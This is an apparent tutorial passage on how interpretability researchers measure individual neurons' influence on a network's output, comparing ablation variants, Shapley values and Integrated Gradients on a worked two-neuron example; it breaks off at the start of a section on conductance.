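# Measuring how neurons influence a network's output: occlusion, gradients, relevance propagation and patching

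## What it means for a neuron to influence an output

An artificial neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple steps. Its neurons hold the intermediate results. Attribution methods rate each neuron's influence on a chosen output, such as the score for "boat" when an image classifier labels a photograph, or the score for one word when a language model continues a sentence. Much of the early work on attribution rated the inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, observed that many papers also speculated about the importance of hidden neurons, those between input and output, and tended to judge it by little more than the size of the number each neuron held.

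### Neurons, layers and gradients

The number that a neuron holds on a given input is its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function f:

h_j = f(w_j1·h_1 + w_j2·h_2 + … + b_j)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer is a set of neurons that take their input from the same earlier activations. A forward pass computes the layers in order, from input to output. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

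Because of the function f, a neuron's effect on the output depends on whether the summed inputs to later neurons are above or below zero, which also depends on the activations of other neurons. Without f, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and a neuron's influence would be its activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

The gradient of an output y with respect to an activation h is the slope of y at the current value of h. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, write it as the change in y divided by a small change ε in h, in the limit as ε shrinks towards zero. If the slope is 2, raising h by 0.01 raises y by about 0.02. The chain rule yields these slopes for all neurons in one backward pass, which starts at the output and multiplies local slopes layer by layer. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to work out how to adjust the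 weights. Attribution methods keep the weights fixed and take slopes with respect to activations or inputs.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel between the parts of the model. Each part computes something from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream after any layer is the original token vector plus everything earlier parts have added.

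The parts are of two kinds. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head computes a weight for each position it can draw on, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each of them, and projects the list back to the original length:

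MLP(h) = W₂·f(W₁·h + b₁) + b₂

The MLP neurons are the numbers in the long list, just before W₂ projects them back. The same definition holds for the gated blocks in many newer models, where each of these numbers is the product of two quantities. Yavuz (2026) uses this definition for three families of gated models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*

It makes sense to score these coordinates individually because f acts on each of them separately, so a different choice of axes would give a different function. The residual stream has no such step, as Barez and colleagues explain, so one could rotate its axes and adjust the neighbouring matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore much less reason to treat a single coordinate of the stream as a unit.

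Transformers normalize the stream at several points, rescaling the vector to a standard size. For a fixed input, this is close to multiplying by one number, so Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations. Intervening on one component can change that number, which alters how strongly all the others count. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

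### Influence as the result of an intervention

A large activation does not make a neuron influential. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that a ReLU's output is never negative, yet the neuron may still push the network's output down. When they switched off filters (groups of neurons that share weights) one at a time in an image classifier, the correlation between a filter's activation and the resulting drop in the classifier's score was 0.07. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) found a similar result in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, where they kept a few neurons of one layer and discarded the rest. The reduced network recognised 71% of the chainsaws in their test when they chose the neurons by a gradient-based influence score, and 21% when they chose them by average activation.

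To establish influence in the causal sense, one has to intervene: overwrite the activation during a run, let the later layers recompute, and compare the outputs. The usual notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The expression do(X = x), as *Directed Information* (2026) sets out, replaces the mechanism that normally produces X with the fixed value x and leaves every other mechanism alone. A trained network fits this scheme without strain, since each neuron has exactly one mechanism, its own formula. Writing do(h = 0) strikes out the formula for h, puts 0 in its place and keeps all the others. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, define the individual causal effect of setting a neuron to a value α on an input x as

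effect = y(x; do(h = α)) − y(x)

Methods that remove neurons usually reverse the subtraction, so that a neuron which supported the output gets a positive score.

Researchers are in a far better position here than in most causal research, because anyone with the weights can run the same network with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine all the activations and the output. Whether a neuron has any influence is also rarely in doubt. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), intervening on a neuron reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream of it, and so merely reproduces the wiring diagram. The size of the effect remains open, and it is not defined until the researcher has chosen an output, a reference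 value and a setting for the other neurons.

A neuron's influence is measured on a chosen **output**, which Leino and colleagues call the quantity of interest. In their image classifier, the neurons with the most influence on the score for "sports car" responded to the wheel and the side of the car. When they switched to the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential neuron responded to the hard top. Both results are correct because they concern different outputs. For language models, a common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) instead combines the effects on the model's accuracy and on its loss, the error measure that training reduces.

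**The reference value.** An intervention replaces the activation with some number, which need not be zero. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, but giving them the values they take on other capital questions changed it by almost nothing. This is because their activations hardly varied from question to question, with a typical size of about 2.5 and a typical deviation of about 0.1. The answer depended on that near-constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried anything about the particular city. A researcher who had tried only zero could easily have concluded that they did. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing the reference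 by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits they use zero because the background is zero. For DNA sequences they use the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence.

A neuron's effect on the output can depend heavily on the activations of the other neurons in its layer, which are fixed by the input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the example y = a·b, where a is 3 and its reference value is 2. Moving a to its reference value lowers y by 5 if b is 5, and by 100 if b is 100. They regard this dependence as a bias in existing scores and remove it by averaging over the other inputs. The average describes the function in general, but someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer on a particular input will want to keep b at its actual value. Averaging also involves choices that affect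 what the result means. Asiaee describes tests that replace each of several internal variables with probability p, and notes that p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 support different claims, because at p = 0.5 about half of the variables change at once.

### Removal, nudge and share

Even with those choices made, "influence" can mean three different things. It can mean how the output would differ without the neuron, or how fast the output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. It can also mean the neuron's share of the output, where the shares of all the neurons must add up to the whole.

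*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to distinguish the nudge from the other two. Two investments, x1 and x2, grow into a total capital of C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 after ten years. An extra dollar in x2 adds almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in x1, so x2 matters more by the nudge, which shows where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into x1 and 1,000 into x2, then x1 supplied 105,000 of the 115,000 total and x2 supplied 10,000. Removing x1 would reduce the total far more than removing x2, and x1 also has the larger share, so x1 matters more by both measures of where the money came from.

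The same confusion arises with images. In the words of *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a gradient is an answer to "what makes this image more/less a car?", but the person viewing the explanation probably wanted to know "what makes this image a car?"

In the investment example, an input's removal effect equals its share because the model is a plain weighted sum and the reference value is zero. The two can differ when a model multiplies its inputs. For example, if y = a·b again, with a = 3 and b = 5, then y = 15 and the slopes are 5 for a and 3 for b. Setting either input to zero makes the product zero, so each has a removal effect of 15, and the two effects add up to 30, twice the output. Shares have to add up to 15. An even split of 7.5 each seems fair, but 10 and 5 also add up to 15. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise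 Relevance Propagation* (2016) defines shares by the condition that they add up to the output, but acknowledges that a good division must meet other criteria too. A removal effect can be measured, whereas a share depends partly on the convention used to divide joint credit.

Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five attribution methods they considered can produce scores that match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs, unless the model behaves linearly. A different formula would not solve this, because a single number per input cannot record how inputs act in combination. The same limit applies to neurons.

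The effects of removing a neuron and nudging it differ most where the function is flat. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a neuron with activation 2, which the next step caps at 1. A small change to the neuron doesn't affect the output, since 1.99 and 2.01 are both capped at 1, but setting the neuron to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. This flatness is called saturation, and it is common enough in real networks that several of the methods exist mainly to deal with it.

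Asking about a nudge requires no reference value, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers an advantage, but it covers only infinitesimal changes. According to the same textbook, removal is more natural to ask about, but good reference values are hard to set and the computation is heavy. Covert and Lee write that "no explanation is wrong, but some procedures are misaligned with user questions." That seems right, provided that whoever reports a score also states which question it answers. Papers that use only the word "importance" often leave readers to work this out.

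### The running example

A network with two neurons of interest is enough to make the methods disagree. Its output is

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6

The formula adds h1 and h2 and caps the result at 1. A middle neuron m takes h1 and h2 with weights of −1 each and a bias of 1, so m = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2). The output then takes m with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1, so y = 1 − m. When h1 + h2 is less than 1, m is 1 minus that sum, so y equals the sum. When the sum is 1 or more, m is 0 and y is 1. With the values given, the sum is 1.6, so m = ReLU(−0.6) = 0 and y = 1.

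The network comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who set both values to 1 to illustrate saturation. With unequal values, we can also see whether a method treats the larger activation differently from the smaller one.

### Why access to the weights does not settle the matter

We can inspect every part of this small network, and anyone who has a large network's weights can do the same. Barez and colleagues write that researchers can observe and intervene on every internal state of an artificial network, unlike those of a brain. They add that manual inspection is impractical at current model sizes, and that the computation behind a behaviour may be spread over many components.

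The direct effect of one neuron on the next can be read from a single weight, but a neuron's total effect on the output runs along every path from the neuron to the output. The gradient multiplies the weights and local slopes along each path, then adds up the results. In a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons per layer, two neurons ten layers apart are joined by 10²⁷ paths. Backpropagation computes this sum efficiently, but the sum is accurate only for very small changes around the current activations. A larger change can push neurons across zero, which changes the slopes along the affected paths. In general, finding the exact effect of removing a neuron requires running the network without it, and a separate run for every component of a large model takes a lot of computation.

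The influence of a group of neurons is harder still to measure, because the effects of individual neurons need not sum to the effect of the group. Yavuz tested every subset of a group of 12 neurons, which took 4,096 interventions per group. Testing every subset of 40 neurons would take about a trillion, and a language model has many thousands of neurons. Researchers looking for a circuit, a small set of connected components that produces a behaviour, therefore have to use scores to decide where to look.

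## Occlusion and ablation: removing a part and measuring the change

In 2012 a convolutional neural network labelled photographs in the ImageNet benchmark with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up, but few people could say how it worked. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a similar network and asked whether it located the object in a photograph or inferred the label from the surroundings.

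In occlusion, researchers cover part of a photograph with a grey square, run the altered photograph through the network and record the probability of the correct label. They then move the square and repeat the run. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and making a heat map from the recorded changes.

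When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped. If the ball stayed visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". For each photograph, Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the fifth-layer filter that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. In a photograph of a car, this filter responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another, the filter responded to faces, but the classifier's answer depended on a dog. They concluded that the network locates objects, though maps of three photographs illustrate this more than they measure it.

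The size of the occluding patch affects the map. Ancona and colleagues occluded the same image with patches of several sizes, and only the larger patches produced a map focused on the main subject. A small patch leaves most of the object visible, which may be enough for the network to label it correctly. They found a related effect with handwritten digits, where they set pixels to zero one at a time and ranked them by the resulting drop in output. Deleting pixels in that order lowered the output quickly at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting them in the order given by Integrated Gradients (covered in the next section) lowered it more. They attribute this to regions with several similar pixels, where no single pixel matters much but deleting several together does.

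Occlusion is also slow, because every position of the patch needs its own run. Testing each pixel of a 224 by 224 image takes 50,176 runs. Grey is itself a reference value. As Ancona and colleagues note, a network has no input that means "missing", so a patch of any colour could also be a real part of a picture.

### From patches to neurons

Ablation applies the same procedure inside the network, by an intervention that sets one neuron's activation h to a reference value r. The score is the resulting drop in the output y on an input x:

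score = y(x) − y(x; do(h = r))

Removing one neuron at a time, with all the others intact, and measuring the change gives each neuron a leave-one-out score. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) distinguishes two uses. Some researchers look for neurons whose removal lowers a model's overall performance, and others for neurons whose removal flips its answer for one particular class.

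The effect of ablating a neuron on one input can differ greatly from the effect over a whole dataset. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* zeroed each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 in turn and measured the effect on every image in a validation set. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. Ablating a neuron only on the images that activate it most would therefore miss most of its effect.

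A part's score can be negative, which means that the output rises when the part is removed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports such a case in the language model Qwen3-8B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Zeroing about five to ten attention heads raised the model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 30.0% to 36.6%. Halving the same heads' activations lowered it to 20.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to two or three answers, but they illustrate that halving a signal need not have half the effect of removing it.

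The running example has the same property. Its output is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6, so y = 1.

- Setting h1 to zero leaves a sum of 0.6, so y falls to 0.6 and h1 scores 0.4.
- Setting h2 to zero leaves a sum of 1, so y stays at 1 and h2 scores 0.
- Setting both to zero takes y to 0, a drop of 1.
- Setting h1 to 0.5 instead of zero leaves a sum of 1.1, so y stays at 1 and h1 scores 0.

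The two leave-one-out scores add up to 0.4, although removing both neurons eliminates the whole output. Deleting h2 because its score is zero would leave the output unchanged, but h1 would then be responsible for all of it. In larger networks, later layers may also partly compensate for a removal, an effect called self-repair. Finding the groups that matter jointly requires ablating all combinations of neurons, which Sajjad and colleagues describe as computationally intractable. They list leave-one-out scores among the approximations researchers use instead, and warn that any of these can miss the right group.

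### What to put in the neuron's place

The result for h1 was 0.4 or 0, depending on the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, require that the replacement carry no information about the current input. Four common kinds of ablation meet this condition.

**Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0, assuming that the rest of the network treats 0 as the absence of a signal. This assumption is plausible for a ReLU neuron, which outputs 0 whenever its summed input is negative, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to hold for components in general. Networks trained with dropout are an exception, because dropout sets random neurons to 0 during training and the later layers learn to work without them. However, Li and Janson expect dropout to spread the same computation over many neurons, which would make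 it harder to locate the source of a behaviour.

**Mean ablation** replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a set of inputs. This keeps the constant part of the signal and removes only the part that varies between inputs. If the output depends linearly on the activation, the average is the constant that minimizes squared error. Li and Janson note that it can be arbitrarily bad otherwise. A neuron that is always 0 or 1 may have an average of 0.5, a value it never takes.

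**Resample ablation** replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random from the same set, and averages the effect over many draws. Every replacement is therefore a value that the neuron produces on some input. The method assumes that inserting this value does not itself disrupt the network while the other neurons are still responding to the original input. Many studies of language models deliberately choose another input that differs from the original only in the detail under study. The section on activation patching covers this variant.

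**Optimal ablation** is Li and Janson's own proposal. It searches for the constant a* that disturbs the output least over a set of inputs:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L( y(x; do(h = a)), y(x) )

L is a loss that measures how far the altered output is from the original one. Gradient descent finds the constant, usually starting from the mean. The neuron's importance is the loss with this constant in place. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss, because the loss of a random replacement is the average of the losses of the constants it draws, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. The method is appropriate if the researcher wants to know the best performance the model could have achieved without the neuron.

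To compare the four on the running example, suppose h1 is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half, while h2 is always 0.6. The original output is then 1 on the first half and 0.6 on the second.

| Ablation of h1 | Replacement | Drop in y when h1 = 1 | Mean squared error over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Resample | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.2 on average | 0.08 |
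| Optimal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Mean ablation doesn't change y for the input we have been using, because 0.5 is still large enough to keep the sum above the cap. For the other half of the inputs, it raises y from 0.6 to 1. The optimal constant, 0.2, makes y 0.8, halfway between the two original outputs, and halves the error.

### Activations the network never produces

An ablation can lower performance by removing information that the neuron carried or by inserting false information. Li and Janson call these effects deletion and spoofing. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappears, a sensible output is 50% for each label, and the resulting moderate loss reflects what the component contributed. If the component instead holds the value belonging to the other input,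 the classifier assigns the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite, which overstates that contribution.

Spoofing can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. Suppose two neurons, a and b, always have equal activations, and a later neuron computes ReLU(a − b). The later neuron is 0 on every real input, so its outgoing weight has no effect and training leaves that weight at an arbitrary value. Setting b to zero makes the later neuron equal to a, and the arbitrary weight now affects the output. The output may change a great deal, but the change doesn't show what b does when the network runs normally.

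Resampling can easily produce unnatural states, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Each value is normal for its neuron, but the pair never occurs. The paper proves that, with enough replacements of this kind, the same thing happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

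Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the later layers. If they cancel out the change, it is harmless to a claim about the output. Grant and colleagues call a change "pernicious" only if it activates hidden pathways or alters behaviour the experiment does not test. Li and Janson add that one can nearly always recover a neuron's activation from the others in its layer, so almost any intervention creates a combination of activations that the network has not produced before. Requiring natural states would therefore rule out nearly all ablation, and it seems more useful to ask how much of a measured effect comes from spoofing.

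Li and Janson estimated how much of the loss from ablation comes from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later layers. They ablated whole attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. Because the optimal constant also carries no information about the input, they attribute the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing. On that reading, most of the loss under zero ablation came from inserting the zero.

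Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain with optimal ablation, because there may be no constant that the later layers treat as neutral. They also accept that, when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, the optimised constants might activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. Finding the constants also adds a training step, which is a burden when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons to score.

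The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on the units most involved in grammatical agreement. For five of the models, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. Average activations in these models were within about 0.0001 of zero, so both methods set the units to almost the same value. In GPT-2, where averages often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

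Recent studies use different ablation methods. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses zero ablation throughout because it found that mean ablation gave more variable results in models that grade other models' answers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tests its main finding on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by replacing activations with zeros, averages or values from matched prompts. Under all three, removing the neurons selected for a domain lowered accuracy in that domain more than removing neurons selected for other domains. The sizes of the drops differed, but the agreement across all three makes the finding much more convincing than a result from a single replacement.

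### Averaging over the order of removal

Leave-one-out gave h2 a score of zero because h1 was still present. If h1 had already been removed, removing h2 would have lowered the output by 0.6. The Shapley value accounts for both cases. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members, and *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies it to the parts of a network.

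The calculation removes the neurons one after another, credits each with the drop at the moment of its removal, and averages over all possible orders. The running example has two:

- If h1 goes first, y falls from 1 to 0.6, and then from 0.6 to 0 when h2 follows. This credits h1 with 0.4 and h2 with 0.6.
- If h2 goes first, y stays at 1, and then falls from 1 to 0 when h1 follows. This credits h2 with 0 and h1 with 1.

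The averages are (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 for h1 and (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 for h2. They add up to 1, the drop from removing both.

For n neurons, let V(S) be the output when only the neurons in the set S remain. The Shapley value of neuron i is

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_S [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out neuron i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Dividing by it gives each size of set equal weight.

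The argument for this formula is that it alone satisfies four conditions. A neuron that never changes the output scores zero. Two neurons that are interchangeable in every set score the same. If the output is a sum of two quantities, each neuron's score is the sum of its scores for those quantities. The scores of all the neurons together account for the whole output. These conditions settle how to divide joint credit, but they do not make a share of 0.3 a better description of h2 than the leave-one-out score of 0, which is the effect of removing h2 alone. The 0.3 comes entirely from the case where h1 is already missing, which never happens when the network runs normally.

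The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of neurons, so the amount of computation doubles with each added neuron. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. Because the number of subsets has more than 5,000 digits, they estimated the values from random orders of removal. To save time, they stopped working through an order once the network's performance had collapsed, and they took more samples for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. On a smaller network, this focused sampling cut the number of samples from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

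Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect, so the ranking finds filters that matter a great deal as a group. The scores still depend on what replaces a removed filter's output. Ghorbani and Zou fixed each removed filter's output at its mean, and the Shapley value averages the effects of that replacement, including any damage from unnatural states.

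### Twelve neurons with a nearly constant signal

Ablation experiments often use random neurons as a control. Even if removing the selected neurons changes the answer and removing random ones does not, the selected neurons may not hold the relevant information. The first study in Yavuz's paper, on capital cities, shows why.

Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions, each with two lettered options such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two of the model's layers. Six had the largest measured effect when set to zero, and the other six had the next largest estimated effect. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model produces its answer.

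Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the logit difference by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after the order of the options was swapped. The effect of zeroing any subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects. In such a group, the order of removal makes no difference, so leave-one-out scores and Shapley values would be nearly equal, and neither would have revealed a problem.

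Tests with other replacement values gave a reason to be cautious about setting activations to zero. Using values from other questions about capitals changed the logit difference by about 1% at most, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter, and using the average over other questions had no effect. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so setting one to zero changed its value about 20 times as much as switching questions normally would.

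We can split each activation into its average and its deviation from the average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Here removing the deviation had almost no effect, so nearly all of the 27% came from removing the average. A neuron that always held 2.5 would work like a bias. We could multiply 2.5 by the neuron's outgoing weights, add the result to the MLP block's bias b₂ and delete the neuron without changing any output. The model's output would still depend on that contribution, but the contribution would be the same for every input, so it could not help distinguish Paris from Stockholm.

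The neurons were nearly constant across questions of one kind in one format, but they might well vary on other text. They could, for instance, signal that the prompt asks for a letter, which Yavuz did not test. Being nearly constant on these questions does not make the neurons useless or the 27% an error.

The study is small, with one model of 0.6 billion parameters, one random group per question and one token position. Yavuz did repeat the selection on ten further questions and found the same pattern, including the same strongest neuron each time. The neurons chosen on the original questions also lowered the logit difference on the new ones by 24%. In his second study, however, on questions that require two steps of reasoning, values from other questions disrupted the answer. He recommends testing a group with values from other inputs as well as comparing it with random neurons. For a group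 of 12, this takes only a few extra runs.

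## Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Ablation takes a separate run for each neuron, and large language models have millions of neurons. One backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every neuron. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate the effects of ablation, and also to divide the output into shares among the neurons.

### Gradient times activation

The gradient ∂y/∂h measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron at its current activation. Removing a neuron with a large gradient may still have little effect on the output. To estimate the effect of removal, we can multiply the gradient by the change in activation that removal would cause.

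A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slopes there, leads to the same product. Let y(u) be the output when we set the neuron to u and leave the rest of its layer alone. For u close to the actual activation h,

y(u) ≈ y(h) + (u − h) · ∂y/∂h

The full expansion has further terms in (u − h)² and higher powers, which this version drops. Setting u to zero and rearranging gives

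y(h) − y(0) ≈ h · ∂y/∂h

The left side is the zero-ablation score, and the right side is gradient times activation. For a reference value r other than zero, the factor h becomes h − r. If r comes from another prompt, the product estimates the effect of a patch (see the section on attribution patching).

In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact as long as no later neuron switches on or off while h moves to zero. In the running example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6, the middle neuron's summed input is −0.6. Its slope there is zero, so h1 and h2 both have zero gradient and score 0. This score is correct for h2, but ablating h1 lowers the output by 0.4. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the estimate can also be too large. If y = ReLU(h − 1) and h = 1.1, the slope is 1 and the score is 1.1, but the output is only 0.1.

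Even so, the product can find neurons that matter. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, used it to look for neurons that help answer questions about everyday life in different countries. They scored each neuron on multiple-choice questions and subtracted its score on the answer options alone, to exclude neurons that only help with the format. They also discarded neurons that scored highly on a reading task whose answer was always a country name. Masking the selected neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% and left general language tasks largely unaffected. This supports the selection as a group, but it does not test whether each neuron's score matches the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

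### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, but its slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient there attributes none of the rise to x. The running example is the same function with two neurons in place of x.

Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope over the whole route from a reference point to the actual values. They designed it for inputs, but it works equally well for a hidden layer if we treat the layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network:

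IG_i = (h_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂h_i ( r + α(h − r) ) dα

Here h and r are the lists of actual and reference values. At α = 0 every neuron has its reference value, and at α = 1 its actual value. In between, every neuron's value has moved the same fraction of the way from reference to actual, so the path is a straight line. The integral is the average slope for neuron i along that line.

The formula follows from the chain rule. As α increases, y changes at a rate equal to the sum of (h_i − r_i) · ∂y/∂h_i over all neurons. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, y(h) − y(r), and each neuron's score is its part of that total.

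For the running example, take (0, 0) as the reference point. The path is then h1 = α and h2 = 0.6α, and their sum is 1.6α. The sum reaches the cap of 1 at α = 0.625. Both slopes are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so the average slope is 0.625 for each neuron:

- h1 scores 1 × 0.625 = 0.625.
- h2 scores 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375.

The two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output. Each neuron's score is proportional to its activation because both neurons have the same slope everywhere on the path.

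A computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. With ten equally spaced points, six fall below the cap, so the scores come out as 0.6 and 0.36. They add up to 0.96 instead of 1, an error of 0.04. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and using more points if it is too far off. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring it within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

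### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms, conditions they think any attribution method should meet. They did so because they could not find an experiment that reliably distinguishes errors in the explanation from errors in the model.

**Sensitivity** requires that if the input and the reference point differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement at x = 2 in the example above.

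**Completeness** requires the scores to add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the reference point. It implies sensitivity, because if the input and the reference point differ in only one feature, that feature must account for the whole change in output.

**Implementation invariance** requires equal scores for any two networks that compute the same function, however they are built. Gradients satisfy this because they depend only on the function. Some methods that pass credit back layer by layer do not, and Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two such methods each produce different scores for a pair of equivalent networks. Hidden neurons are part of the implementation, so for them the axiom can only apply to the function from their layer to the output.

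Any path from the reference point to the actual values gives scores that meet all three of these conditions, as long as no feature reverses direction along the way. Among single paths, only the straight line also guarantees equal scores for two interchangeable features with equal values. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) sets out the theoretical case for Integrated Gradients, which is that it satisfies the axioms, that established rivals fail at least one, and that only path methods can satisfy them all.

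The Shapley value averages over several paths, one for each order of moving the features one at a time from the reference point to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with Integrated Gradients on the function min(x1, x2), with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a reference point of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1 because x1 is the smaller value along the whole line, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

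### The path decides the question

We can also move one neuron at a time, holding the other at its actual value. With h2 fixed at 0.6, the slope for h1 is 1 until h1 reaches 0.4 and 0 after that, so h1 scores 0.4. With h1 fixed at 1, the sum is at or above the cap along the whole path, so h2 scores 0. These scores equal the effects of zero ablation.

| What moves from zero to its actual value | Score of h1 | Score of h2 |
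|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 together, in a straight line | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| h1 first, then h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 first, then h1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| h1 only, with h2 held at 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| h2 only, with h1 held at 1 | none | 0 |

The averages of the second and third rows are the Shapley values from the previous section, 0.7 and 0.3.

Integrating the gradient along one neuron gives the same result as ablating it because adding up the slopes of a function of one variable always gives the difference between its end values. Ancona and colleagues use this to write the occlusion of a single feature as an integrated gradient. Integrating along one neuron therefore has no advantage over ablation, which gives the same number from one altered run without any approximation. Integrating along the straight line that changes all the neurons together divides their joint effect among them. The 0.375 is h2's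 share of that joint effect, not the effect of removing h2 alone.

### Versions for hidden neurons

Scaling a hidden layer's activations directly, as in the running example, can create combinations that no input produces. Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid this by drawing the straight line between inputs. They start from a reference input, such as a black image, and turn it gradually into the actual image while the network computes the hidden activations at each stage. The conductance of a hidden neuron h is the part of the change in output that passes through it:

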